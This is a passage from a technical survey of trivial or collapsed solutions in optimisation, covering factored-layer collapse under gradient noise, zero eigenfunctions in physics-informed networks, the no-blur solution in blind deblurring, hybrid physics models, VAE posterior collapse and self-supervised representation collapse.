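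Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Learning the identity*. They trained networks to copy their input, using labels equal to the input plus random noise. The networks had two residual layers, each of which adds a contribution to what it receives. Such a network copies its input if both contributions are zero, but also if the layers make changes that cancel out, for example when one doubles the input and the other halves the result. All these solutions have the same expected loss.

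Arditi and colleagues compared layers with a single weight matrix to layers with a product of two matrices. In the linear networks, both versions started from the same nonzero contributions and could represent the same functions. Training ran for 800,000 steps without weight decay. The table shows the total size of the layers' contributions after training, relative to the input and averaged over six runs.

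| Layers | Label noise | Single matrix | Product of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | equal in all directions | 0.91 | 0.0016 |
| Linear | unequal | 1.20 | 0.0016 |
| ReLU | equal in all directions | 0.87 | 0.0028 |
| ReLU | unequal | 0.80 | 0.0030 |

Arditi and colleagues explain that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately as if the loss had an extra term, η/4 times the average squared size of the batch gradient. Because the labels are noisy, the batch gradients are generally not zero even when the network copies perfectly. In the factored version, however, the gradient with respect to each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, so if all the matrices are zero, every batch gradient is zero and so is the extra term. They prove that no other perfect solution of the linear network makes the extra term zero.

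The collapse did no harm here because copying requires nothing from the network's layers, and the factored networks copied more accurately than the others. The experiment shows that noise can drive a factored layer to zero, but not that it would do so when the task requires that layer. Arditi and colleagues used small networks, fresh data at every step and a constant step size. In two-dimensional tests, their approximation was less accurate when the inputs and the label noise varied most along directions 45° apart than when those directions were the same or perpendicular.

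Noise also undermines the protection a good starting point gives. Hofmann shows that noisy targets keep shrinking the difference between the two squared factors, even after the fit can no longer improve. In the two-sensor example, noise that entered after the gain, such as rounding, would have this effect. With η = 0.01 and noise of typical size 0.1, g² − e² would halve about every 100,000 steps. Since the search also holds the product of g and e near zero, both g and e would eventually approach zero, even if the search started at g = 1, b = 0.

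### Searches that use no gradients

An evolutionary search makes random changes to candidate solutions, scores the results and keeps the best. In other searches, a language model proposes the changes, often as edits to a program. All the experiments above used gradients, so we can only infer which findings apply to these two kinds of search from how they compare scores.

Any search that keeps the candidate with the best score will choose g = 0 over a solution that scores even 0.00075 worse, unless the scores are too noisy to reveal the difference. It can do so in a single comparison, whereas gradient descent needs thousands of steps.

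The conserved quantity comes from the gradient, so it does not carry over to a search that doesn't use gradients. When several solutions score perfectly, the result of such a search depends on which ones it proposes most often. Suppose a gain and three drift corrections can each take ten values, one of the gain's values is zero, and each correction has a single correct value. Only 9 settings with a nonzero gain score perfectly, because all three corrections must be right, but all 1,000 settings with a zero gain do. A search that tried settings at random and stopped at the first perfect score would therefore end at zero gain about 99% of the time, and each additional correction would raise that percentage. A language model does not propose settings at random, so these odds do not apply to it, but it can set a gain to zero in one edit.

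Saddle points are less of an obstacle for optimisers that don't use gradients. At w = θ = 0 in the example from Yang and colleagues, changing one parameter leaves the loss at ½, so a search that changes one parameter at a time and rejects ties would never leave. A search that changes both at once, or accepts ties, can escape. A search that makes only small changes would still get stuck at the bad minimum with three factors, but it could escape with one large jump.

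The effect of noise carries over least to other optimisers. In stochastic gradient descent the noise shrinks as the factors approach zero, whereas random changes of a fixed size keep moving a parameter away from it. An evolutionary search that multiplies parameters by random amounts would have the same downward bias as the 1.5 and 0.5 example, and could never change a parameter that had reached exactly zero. Selection would oppose that bias if smaller values scored worse, but in the two-sensor example a smaller gain never scores worse.

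## Zero solutions in equation solving, deblurring and physical models

The disagreement D in the two-sensor example has the same form as a loss that physicists use to solve equations with neural networks. The loss is a product of two unknowns. The physicists want to find one of them, but setting the other to zero gives a perfect score.

### The zero eigenfunction

A differential operator L uses a function's rates of change to turn it into another function, usually one with a different shape. For certain functions f, called eigenfunctions, L only multiplies f by a number λ, the eigenvalue, so that Lf = λf. In quantum mechanics, f describes where a particle is likely to be and λ is its energy.

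Jin, Mattheakis and Protopapas (2022), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Quantum Eigenvalue Problems*, searched for both unknowns together. A network takes a position x and outputs f(x), and λ is one more adjustable parameter. The loss is the average, over M sample points, of

(Lf(x) − λf(x))².

If f is zero everywhere, this loss is zero for every value of the energy λ. The boundary conditions do not exclude this solution, since most of these problems require f to be zero at the edges of the region.

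The simplest case is a particle in a box between x = 0 and x = 1, where L takes the second derivative of f and multiplies it by −½. The function A sin(πx) is zero at both walls, and its energy is π²/2, or about 4.93. If the current guess for the energy is E, the loss averaged over the box is

(A²/2)(π²/2 − E)².

The amplitude A plays the role of the gain g, and E plays the role of the drift correction b.

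Linear algebra textbooks avoid the problem by defining an eigenvector as nonzero, and usually scale it to unit length. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, so the length can be fixed without losing information. In the box, the equivalent rule is that f² must integrate to 1, which requires A = √2. The loss is then (π²/2 − E)², which is zero only at the correct energy.

An earlier version of the method added two penalties, 1/f² and 1/λ², which grow without limit as the function or the eigenvalue approaches zero. Jin and colleagues point out that neither penalty can reach zero unless the solution becomes infinitely large, so both introduce errors. In the box with A fixed at √2, for example, adding 1/E² to the loss raises the best energy from 4.935 to 4.943.

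Their replacement is a normalisation loss, the square of the difference between the sum of f² over the sample points and its required value. With 100 points in a box of length 1, the sum should be 100, so the loss is 10,000 when f is zero and falls to zero when f has the right size. The loss also has a physical meaning, because f² is the probability density of finding the particle at each point, and the total probability must be 1. The physicists wanted a function that describes a particle, but the differential equation does not include this requirement.

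Jin and colleagues also penalise overlap between the current function and those already found, so that the search finds several energies in turn. This penalty does not exclude the zero function, which has no overlap with any other function. Their test for accepting a solution does not exclude it either, because the test requires the equation loss to be low and to have stopped improving. In one run, the search settled at a false energy of about 1.8, which the program rejected because the loss was too high. The zero function would have passed this test, so the method relies on the normalisation loss to exclude it.

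The energies were within 0.5% of the exact values for a single potential well, 0.7% for a double well and 4.1% for the hydrogen atom. These results show that the full method works, but not how often the search would have collapsed without normalisation, because Jin and colleagues report no runs without it.

A search can also end at zero when zero does not solve the equation. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) examines equations with a forcing term, a given function that the solution has to match after differentiation, so zero scores poorly. But Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump towards a point where the gradient vanishes, can settle at a saddle as easily as at a minimum. The network's output is a weighted sum of functions learned by its earlier layers. When all the weights in that sum are zero, changing the earlier layers does not affect the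 output, so those layers have no gradient. The weights have no gradient either if the second derivatives of the learned functions are uncorrelated with the forcing term. In the experiments, Newton's method converged to such a point. A normalisation loss would not be appropriate here because the forcing term already determines the size of the solution.

### The no-blur solution

In a blurred photograph, each pixel is a weighted average of neighbouring points in the scene, and the weights make up the blur kernel. Blind deblurring tries to recover both the sharp image and the kernel from the photograph alone.

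A standard approach minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the mismatch between the photograph and the estimated image blurred with the estimated kernel. The second is a penalty on the differences d between neighbouring pixels, usually the sum of |d|^α. Sharp photographs have many tiny differences and a few large ones, and values of α between 0.5 and 0.8 describe them well.

*Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) identified two trivial solutions. The first comes from scale. Halving the image and doubling the kernel leaves the match unchanged and reduces the penalty, so the optimiser can keep improving the score by fading the image towards zero. Requiring the kernel's weights to add up to 1 prevents this.

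The second is the no-blur solution, in which the kernel puts all its weight on the central pixel and the "sharp" image is the blurry photograph itself. This pair reproduces the photograph exactly. Without noise, the true image and kernel also reproduce it exactly, so which pair scores better depends on the penalty.

A row of pixels is enough to show how the penalty can favour blur. Take an edge, where the brightness steps from 0 to 1, and a peak, where a single pixel has brightness 1 and all the others 0. The blur replaces each pixel by the average of itself and its two neighbours. The penalties are:

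| α | Edge, sharp | Edge, blurred | Peak, sharp | Peak, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.22 |

At α = 0.5, blurring raises the penalty for the edge but lowers it for the peak. Real photographs contain a lot of fine texture, which behaves more like the peak. Levin and colleagues blurred a photograph and compared the penalties of the sharp and blurred versions at this α, window by window. The sharp version had the lower penalty in 3% of windows of 15 × 15 pixels, 1% of windows of 25 × 25, and none of 45 × 45. Those few windows were next to strong edges.

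The no-blur solution is trivial, but no parameter is inert there, because changing the kernel alone would spoil the match.

The designers wanted an image that looks like a typical sharp photograph, so they based the penalty on the statistics of such photographs. But a uniform grey image has the lowest penalty. Levin and colleagues note that this problem remains even if the statistical model is exactly right.

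Levin and colleagues recommend estimating the kernel first, by considering all the images that could have produced the photograph instead of only the best one. Suppose, for example, that the kernel k and the image x are single numbers, that kx = 2 with negligible noise, and that x typically has a size of about 1. The joint estimate makes x as small as possible and k as large as possible. Choosing the k that makes an observation of 2 most probable, averaged over all values of x, instead gives k = 2, which puts x at its typical size. Levin and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate approaches the true kernel as the image grows. A larger image provides more evidence about the kernel, which stays the same size, whereas the joint estimate also has to find the new pixel values.

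One test used 1,000 rows of ten pixels from a photograph, blurred with a kernel five pixels wide. Scoring the sharp image and the kernel jointly favoured a width of 1, meaning no blur, while the exact score for the kernel alone favoured 5. A second test used 32 images made from four scenes and eight real camera blurs. The joint method returned kernels close to no blur. On one of these images, its error was 15.2 times the error obtained with the true kernel, compared with 1.7 times for an approximate kernel-only method by Fergus and colleagues. A kernel-only method with a cruder image model did worse than both on that image, at 18.6 times, so estimating the kernel alone does not guarantee a good result.

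### How some deblurring algorithms escape

These results seemed to conflict with practice, because an algorithm published by Chan and Wong in 1998 uses a joint objective with α = 1 and still finds good kernels, even when it starts at the no-blur solution. In *Total Variation Blind Deconvolution*, Perrone and Favaro (2014) found that the objective favours no blur, and that the algorithm succeeds because it does not minimise that objective.

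The first finding has a short proof. Blurring an image replaces the differences between its pixels with weighted averages of those differences, which cannot increase their total size when α is at least 1. Without noise, the objective value of the no-blur solution is therefore never higher than that of the true one.

The second depends on when the algorithm rescales the kernel. For example, a kernel of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) blurs an edge from −1 to 1 into −1, −⅓, ⅓, 1. The algorithm starts by assuming no blur, then alternates between improving the image and improving the kernel. With a strong penalty, the first image step produces a sharp edge with too little contrast, such as one from −0.3 to 0.3.

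If the kernel's weights must add up to 1 while the algorithm fits them, no blur is the best choice. The pixel to the left of the edge is −0.3 but should be −⅓, and any blur would move it further from that value. If the weights can add up to any total, the kernel can restore the missing contrast. Weights of 1.11 each turn the faint edge into −1, −⅓, ⅓, 1, which matches the photograph exactly. The algorithm then divides the weights by their total and obtains (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the true kernel.

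Perrone and Favaro prove that for simple edges and three-pixel blurs, some penalty strengths let this procedure find the true kernel in two steps, while exact minimisation stays at the no-blur solution. When they plotted the cost along the algorithm's path, it rose before it fell. A simplified version of the algorithm performed about as well as the leading methods on the test images of Levin and colleagues. An optimiser that enforced the constraint properly would have produced worse results.

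Other researchers have questioned how general the failure is. *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* (2013) argues that a joint estimate can avoid the no-blur solution if it includes suitable assumptions about the kernel, which Levin and colleagues left out. In *A Clearer Picture of Blind Deconvolution* (2014), Perrone and Favaro report Wipf and Zhang's finding that penalties with α of 0.5 or less can favour sharp images. In *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation* (2016), Cho and Lee rewrote the objective and gave conditions under which the correct solution scores better than no blur. These results narrow the claim, but at α = 0.5 the blurred image still scored better than the sharp one in almost all the windows that Levin and colleagues tested.

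The rule that fixes the kernel's scale also matters. In *Normalized Blind Deconvolution*, Jin, Roth and Favaro (2018) observe that making the weights add up to 1 is an arbitrary choice, and that making their squares add up to 1 instead can make simple penalties work much better. Under the second rule, three equal weights are each 0.577 and add up to 1.73, so the matching sharp image must be fainter by that factor. At α = 1, this lowers the sharp edge's penalty from 1 to 0.58, which breaks the tie in the table in its favour. The sharp peak's penalty falls from 2 to 1.15, still above the blurred peak's 0.67.

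Blur remains an easy way to satisfy objectives based on image statistics. In *KC-3DGS*, Banerjee, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built three-dimensional scenes from photographs. They tried a loss that penalises differences in kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) between coarse and fine levels of detail. They found that uniformly blurry images satisfy it, and proved that even a constant image does. They fixed this by comparing the kurtosis of each rendered image with that of a real photograph from the same viewpoint. Blind deblurring cannot use this fix because it has no sharp photograph to compare with.

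### Networks that absorb the physics

Scientists often know only part of the equation that governs a system. For a pendulum, they might know the form of the force that pulls it back to the centre but have no formula for friction. A hybrid model adds a neural network to supply the missing part:

rate of change = F_p + F_a,

where F_p is the known equation, with unknown physical coefficients, and F_a is the network. Training adjusts both to reproduce the observed motion.

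A flexible enough network can reproduce the motion for any coefficients by supplying the difference between the true rate of change and F_p. The coefficients still affect F_p, but they are unidentifiable, so their fitted values carry no information about the physics. The scientists wanted the equation to explain as much as possible, but the training objective measured only the accuracy of the sum of F_p and the network's output.

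Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, add this preference to the objective. Their method, APHYNITY, looks for the smallest network contribution that still reproduces the data:

minimise ‖F_a‖, subject to F_p + F_a matching the observed motion.

Here ‖F_a‖ is the overall size of the network's contribution across the data. The solution is provably unique if, for every possible law of motion, the family of known equations contains exactly one closest member. In practice, the program minimises ‖F_a‖ plus the forecasting error multiplied by a weight that increases during training. The physical coefficients must stay above a small positive value, so the optimiser cannot remove a physical term by setting its coefficient to zero.

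A unique solution can be wrong. Suppose the known equation models a pendulum's restoring force as −aθ, where θ is the angle and the true a is 2, but omits another force, −0.5θ. The network's contribution is smallest when a = 2.5, because the equation then accounts for both forces.

Friction can cause the same problem. Yin and colleagues consider a pendulum with a = 2 and a friction force of −2 times its velocity, and conclude that the contribution is smallest at a = 2. This is correct if angle and velocity are uncorrelated across the data. But angle and velocity are strongly correlated over the single decaying swing in their example, and the contribution averaged along that swing is smallest at a = −0.67.

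Their experiments used simulated systems, so they could compare the fitted coefficients with the true ones. The table shows the average percentage error in the coefficients for the equation alone, the equation plus an unrestricted network, and APHYNITY.

| System | Known equation | Equation alone | Unrestricted network | APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion | incomplete | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
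| Reaction and diffusion | complete | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |
| Damped wave | incomplete | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Damped wave | complete | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Damped pendulum | incomplete | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Damped pendulum | complete | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |

(For the 8.4% figure, the main text of the paper gives 6.39%.)

When the equation was incomplete, even an unrestricted network made the coefficients much more accurate, because they no longer compensated for the missing effects. APHYNITY improved them further, though only slightly for the pendulum.

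The clearest damage occurred in the reaction-diffusion system when the equation was already complete. The network had nothing useful to add, and including it raised the error from 0.17% to 25.4%. The forecasts also became less accurate, but they were still far better than those of a network without any equation, so a scientist looking only at the forecasts might not have noticed the problem. The network's contribution was also small, with a squared size of 0.015, compared with about 70 when the equation was incomplete. APHYNITY reduced it to 0.0000015.

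The network did not take over completely in any of these experiments. The experiments show that an unrestricted network can distort physical coefficients, and that penalising its size can largely prevent this when the equation is complete. They do not test what happens when the coefficients have lost all connection with the data.

Recovering the coefficients was harder when they varied between examples. In another test, each pendulum had its own period and friction, and a second network estimated both from the first part of the pendulum's motion. Even with the complete equation, the average error in the friction coefficient was 152% when the equation was used alone and 62% with APHYNITY. The error in the period was only about 3%.

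## Latent variables that a model learns to ignore

In a hybrid physical model, a flexible network can reproduce the data whatever the physical coefficients are. A similar problem affects models with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help to explain the data. For example, the topic of a sentence influences its words, and an engineer might want a model to infer the topic from the words alone.

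The variational autoencoder (VAE), a common model of this kind, consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes an example x, such as a sentence or an image, and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of a short list of numbers, the latent code z. The program draws z at random from bell curves with those means and variances. The decoder takes z and assigns a probability to every possible example. The prior, which is the distribution of z when x is unknown, is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each entry.

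Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, reconstruction, is high when the decoder makes the original example probable given its code. The second term is the divergence of the encoder's distribution q(z|x) from the prior p(z). For an entry with mean m and variance s², it equals ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1) nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero only when m = 0 and s² = 1. An entry with m = 1 and s² = 0.25 has a divergence of 0.82 nats, so the objective penalises any information that passes through the code.

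Many decoders generate a sentence by predicting each word from the previous ones. A powerful enough decoder of this kind can represent any distribution over sentences without using z. The optimiser can then reduce the divergence to zero by setting every mean to 0 and every variance to 1. The code z becomes random noise unrelated to x, and the decoder does not use it. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the posterior, the distribution of z given x, has become the same as the prior.

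The zeroed factor here is the decoder's sensitivity to z, which multiplies every reconstruction gradient that reaches the encoder, so those gradients are zero too. The encoder's parameters still affect the divergence term, but that term only pulls the encoder's distribution back towards the prior.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues gave an early detailed account in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). They wanted the code to capture properties of whole sentences, such as style and topic. With straightforward training, almost every run ended with a divergence of zero, and the model behaved like an ordinary language model. The objective rewards making sentences probable, which a decoder can do without a summary of the sentence.

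### Whether ignoring the code is the best solution

One explanation is that the objective really does favour the collapsed solution. The objective can also be written as

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the whole model gives to the example and p(z|x) is the model's true posterior. The encoder only approximates this posterior, and the second term is the cost of the mismatch. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, interpret the negative of the objective as the average length of a message that transmits the data. No message can be shorter on average than the entropy of the data, and any mismatch adds to its length. If the decoder ignores z, the true posterior is the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. A decoder that can model the data alone therefore achieves the shortest possible message by ignoring the code.

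Suppose that images have two pixels, either both black or both white, with equal probability. Their entropy is 1 bit. A decoder that chooses the first pixel at random and copies it to the second reaches 1 bit without using the latent variable z. If z carries information about the colour, the true posteriors for the black and white images must differ, and their average must be the prior. The prior is a single bell curve, which cannot be an average of two different bell curves. An encoder that outputs only bell curves therefore cannot match both posteriors, and the message is longer than 1 bit.

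Weakening the decoder moves information into the code, as the argument predicts. When Bowman and colleagues trained a decoder without access to the previous words, the divergence rose from 2 to 15 nats per sentence. Chen and colleagues limited their image decoder to a small window around each pixel, so it could model texture but not overall shape. On handwritten digits, the code then carried 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits when the decoder could not use neighbouring pixels. On colour photographs, the code often lost some of the colour, which is easy to predict from nearby pixels. Giving the decoder only greyscale neighbours restored the colour to the code.

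A second explanation is that the dynamics of training cause the collapse. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) tracked 500 examples from an artificial dataset, using a one-dimensional latent variable z. At the start, neither the encoder's distribution nor the true posterior depended on the input x. As the decoder started to use z, the true posterior began to move away from the prior. The encoder's distribution changed too slowly to match it, so the mismatch grew. The optimiser can reduce a mismatch by changing either network, and in this case it made the decoder ignore z again.

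To test this explanation, He and colleagues updated the encoder many times before each decoder update. They stopped the extra updates once the information in the code no longer increased, usually within five passes through the data. The table gives their results on Yahoo texts, averaged over five runs. The first column of figures estimates how improbable new texts are under the model, so lower is better.

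| Training | Negative log-likelihood | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone, no code | 328.0 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 |
| Divergence weight raised gradually to 1 | 328.6 | 0.0 |
| Divergence weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 |
| Divergence weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 |
| Extra encoder updates and gradual weight | 326.7 | 5.7 |

The extra updates prevented collapse without changing the model or the objective, but they made training two to four times slower. The last row also beats the decoder alone, so this decoder was not powerful enough to make the code useless, which the coding argument requires it to be. However, the likelihood estimates largely leave out the encoder's mismatch, which the training objective includes. They show that a better model existed, but not how much better it scored on that objective.

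### The threshold in probabilistic PCA

Collapse can also occur without an encoder or a powerful decoder. Probabilistic PCA is a much simpler latent-variable model, in which the data are a weighted sum of the latent entries plus random noise of variance σ² in every direction. The posterior has an exact formula, so collapse in this model cannot come from approximating it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) splits data into perpendicular directions and measures the variance along each. Suppose one latent entry with weight w accounts for a direction in which the data have variance v. The model predicts a variance of w² + σ² there, and its average cost per data point, apart from a constant, is

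½[ln(w² + σ²) + v/(w² + σ²)].

This loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals v, which gives w² = v − σ². If v is smaller than σ², the predicted variance is too large even with w = 0. Any nonzero weight would increase it further, so the best weight is zero. This rule resembles the soft-thresholding that weight decay causes in a product of two factors, except that here the noise variance sets the threshold and the rule applies to the squared weight.

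With a noise variance of 1, three directions give:

| Variance of the data | Squared weight | Posterior variance of the latent entry | Information in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third entry has collapsed. Its posterior is the prior, and its value has no effect on the data.

Whether this is a failure depends on where the noise variance came from. If the engineers know that their instrument adds noise of variance 1, a measured variance of 0.6 is probably due to chance in a small sample, and the zero is correct. But if 1 was only a default setting, the model may be missing real structure. Suppose the data have seven more directions, each with variance 0.1. If the model has three latent entries and also estimates the noise, the best noise variance is 0.1, the average variance of the directions left out. The squared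 weights are then 3.9, 1.4 and 0.5, so the third entry is active.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) used this model to question the common view that the divergence term causes collapse. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the usual VAE objective.) The paper proved that a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder has no local maxima beyond those of exact probabilistic PCA. When the noise is fixed at too high a level, a zero weight is a stable solution. When the model also learns the noise, the same point becomes a saddle, because reducing the noise improves the fit and lets the model use the missing direction.

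They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent entries on handwritten digits. They counted an entry as collapsed if its divergence was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images.

| Noise variance, fixed or initial | Collapsed entries, noise fixed | Collapsed entries, noise learned | Objective, noise learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | −1,025 |
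| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | −1,031 |

The results with fixed noise follow the pattern in probabilistic PCA, though in similar tests on photographs of faces, lowering the noise did not always reduce the share of collapsed entries. The results with learned noise do not fit the linear theory. All these runs ended at a noise variance between about 1.2 and 1.3, but the share of collapsed entries still depended on the starting value. Lucas and colleagues suggest that local optima contribute to collapse in deep models. The runs with the best objective had nearly half their entries collapsed, so a lower collapse rate does not necessarily mean a better model of the data.

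### An equivalence, and a tie

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that in all these models the posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. They call a latent variable non-identifiable, for a given dataset and fitted model, if the probability of the data is the same for every value of the variable. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "unidentifiable" and close to what it means for a parameter to be inert.

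The proof uses Bayes' rule:

p(z|x) = p(z) × p(x|z) / p(x).

If p(x|z) is the same for every z, it equals its average over the prior, which is p(x). The fraction p(x|z)/p(x) is then 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction is 1 wherever the prior is nonzero, so p(x|z) = p(x) for those values of z and does not depend on z.

The main example has two well-separated clusters of data. The model picks a cluster label z, 1 or 2, with equal probability. It then draws a second latent variable, w, from that label's bell curve, and a flexible function turns w into a data point. In an informative fit, the two bell curves differ and each produces one cluster, so a data point's cluster identifies its label. In a collapsed fit, both labels have the same bell curve, and the function maps part of it to one cluster and the rest to the other. The collapsed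 fit still produces both clusters in the right proportions, but the label has no effect, and every data point has a 50% chance of either label.

Both fits give the data the same distribution, so the intended solution and the collapsed one have the same likelihood, which is the highest possible. As in the two-sensor example, the score can't be used to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues also consider data with only one cluster. Two identical bell curves then describe the data accurately, and the label collapses because there are no separate clusters for it to identify.

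The theorem identifies collapsed solutions but doesn't explain why an optimiser reaches them. It also applies only to the exact posterior. An encoder can output the prior for every input while the true posterior still depends on x, and He and colleagues observed this state early in training. The explanations are compatible because the coding argument and the PCA threshold describe when the objective favours a collapsed solution, while the lagging encoder is one way to reach such a solution even when a better one exists.

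*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) also traces collapse to the model, attributing it to factor indeterminacy: observed data do not fix the values of latent factors, even in a linear model. It proposes the name "latent variable collapse". But factor indeterminacy can be partial. In the PCA example, none of the three latent entries is known exactly, yet only the third carries no information.

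### Making the divergence positive

Bowman and colleagues proposed starting with a weight of zero on the divergence and raising it gradually to 1, so that the encoder can put information into the code before the divergence term penalises it for doing so. On a standard set of newspaper sentences, this schedule, combined with hiding some of the previous words from the decoder, kept the divergence at 2 nats. The total score was 101, slightly worse than an ordinary language model's 100.

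Gradual weighting changes the path of training but not the final objective, and the code often collapses later. In He and colleagues' experiments, it ended with zero divergence on both text datasets, though it helped when combined with extra encoder updates. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, tried many schedules on small photographs, and the divergence collapsed each time as the weight approached 1. A permanently lower weight keeps the code active, but at 0.2 the Yahoo model fit its data noticeably worse.

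Another approach sets a minimum for the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The "free bits" method, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), removes the incentive to push the divergence of a group of latent entries below a chosen level. In a 24-layer image model, this led to fuller use of the latent layers. Razavi and colleagues found the method hard to tune, and instead chose the encoder's distributions so that they could never match the prior. In the simplest version, the prior has variance 1 and the encoder's variance is fixed at a different value, such as 0.25. The divergence is then at least ½(0.25 − ln 0.25 − 1), or about 0.32 nats per entry, whatever mean the encoder outputs. Their main version uses a prior in which successive entries are correlated and an encoder that treats them as independent.

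On CIFAR-10 photographs, this model used 2.83 bits per colour value, the same as its decoder alone, while sending about 30 bits per image through the code. On text, it did slightly worse than the decoder alone, at 3.58 nats per word or word fragment compared with 3.55. Without the minimum, the divergence on CIFAR-10 fell almost to zero within a few thousand steps and never recovered.

However, an encoder can meet a minimum divergence trivially. If it outputs mean 0 and variance 0.25 for every image, it reaches the minimum of 0.32 nats but sends no information. Similarly, He and colleagues found that during gradual weighting the divergence rose early in training but the code carried little information about the input. Razavi and colleagues therefore checked the code separately. A simple classifier given only the code identified the object in up to 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, and images generated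 from the same code shared their overall layout.

### Decoders that must respond to the code

Wang and colleagues instead changed the decoder so that two different codes can never produce the same distribution over examples. Such a decoder is called injective, and by their theorem its exact posterior cannot equal the prior. They built it from neural networks whose outputs are gradients of convex functions, and proved that it can still represent any data distribution that an ordinary VAE can.

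They measured the share of latent entries whose average value varied between inputs. It rose from 0.1 to 1.0 on pictures of clothing, from 0.02 to 1.0 on handwritten characters, and from 0 to 0.8 on one text dataset and 0.7 on another. The fit to new images also improved. The fit to text changed little, and was slightly worse than with the extra encoder updates of He and colleagues. Injective decoders take considerably more computation to train, because each step requires gradients of gradients.

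The guarantee excludes only exact collapse. A decoder that multiplies the code by 0.001 is injective, but if the noise variance is 1, the code carries less than a millionth of a nat of information. Wang and colleagues showed the same effect in probabilistic PCA, using a sampling method that needs no encoder. As they raised the noise, the posterior approached the prior.

### Variance equalisation and certified information

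*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) changes how the code is sampled. An ordinary VAE adds noise of size s to each entry's mean. λ-VAE adds noise of size s^λ, with λ of at least 1, but still uses s to calculate the divergence. With s = 0.8 and λ = 3, the decoder receives noise of size 0.51, while the divergence is calculated for noise of size 0.8. This strengthens the reconstruction gradient for entries that are close to collapse and tends to give all entries a similar variance.

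In models with 30 latent entries, the number of collapsed entries fell from 16 to 1 on handwritten digits and from 13 to 0 on handwritten characters. The reported negative log-likelihood on the digits fell from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, but this improvement needs caution, because the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood if its divergence term assumes more noise than the decoder receives. At the strongest setting, Demisse's formula gives each corrected entry a sampling variance of about 0.01. If the reported score computes the divergence with a variance of 0.16, which is typical of the trained entries, the correct divergence would be about 1.3 nats higher per entry, or 39 nats over 30 entries, which is more than the whole improvement. The strongest setting also produced worse images from random codes, while a milder one improved them.

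Demisse also compared two models with decoders that predict each pixel from earlier ones. Their scores were almost the same, at 3.52 and 3.49 bits per colour value, but one decoder was 6.2 times as sensitive to the code as the other.

Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *RST*, test directly whether a VAE's code carries specified information. Before training, they fix a "teacher", which assigns class probabilities to each input, and a reader, which turns a code into class probabilities. If the code is independent of the input, the reader's average probabilities are the same for every input, and its mismatch with the teacher is at least a known amount. A smaller mismatch therefore proves that the code carries information about the teacher's classes.

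For example, if two classes are equally common and the teacher assigns almost all its probability to one class for each input, I is about 1 bit. A reader that always assigns 80% probability to the right class has a mismatch of about 0.32 bits, so the code must carry at least 0.68 bits about the class.

Zhang and colleagues added the mismatch to the training objective and tested the method on five image datasets. The average margin, I minus the mismatch, was between 1.3 and 2.0 for their models and negative for ordinary VAEs. A negative margin does not prove collapse, because an ordinary VAE may store the same information in a form that the fixed reader cannot interpret. A positive margin does not show that the decoder uses the information either, because the main experiments certify the means that the encoder outputs, and a decoder could ignore those means without changing the margin.

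## Encoders that give every input the same output

A collapsed VAE still has a decoder that models the data. Other methods have no decoder and train an encoder by comparing its outputs with one another, so an encoder that gives every input the same output can get a perfect score.

Self-supervised learning trains networks on data without labels. A common approach makes two altered copies of an image, called views, by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. It then trains an encoder to give both views similar codes. Cropping and recolouring usually leave the subject recognisable, so a code that suits both views should describe the subject. Researchers measure how useful the codes are by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier on its output. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies below are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where guessing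 gives 0.1%.

The simplest objective is the average squared distance between the two codes,

E‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²,

where f is the encoder and x₁ and x₂ are the views. This is the disagreement D of the two-sensor example, with codes in place of readings. It is zero if f gives every image the same code. The input is then inert, since replacing a picture of a dog with one of a lorry changes neither the code nor the score. Many methods scale every code to length 1, which excludes a code of all zeros, but every image can still receive the same code of length 1.

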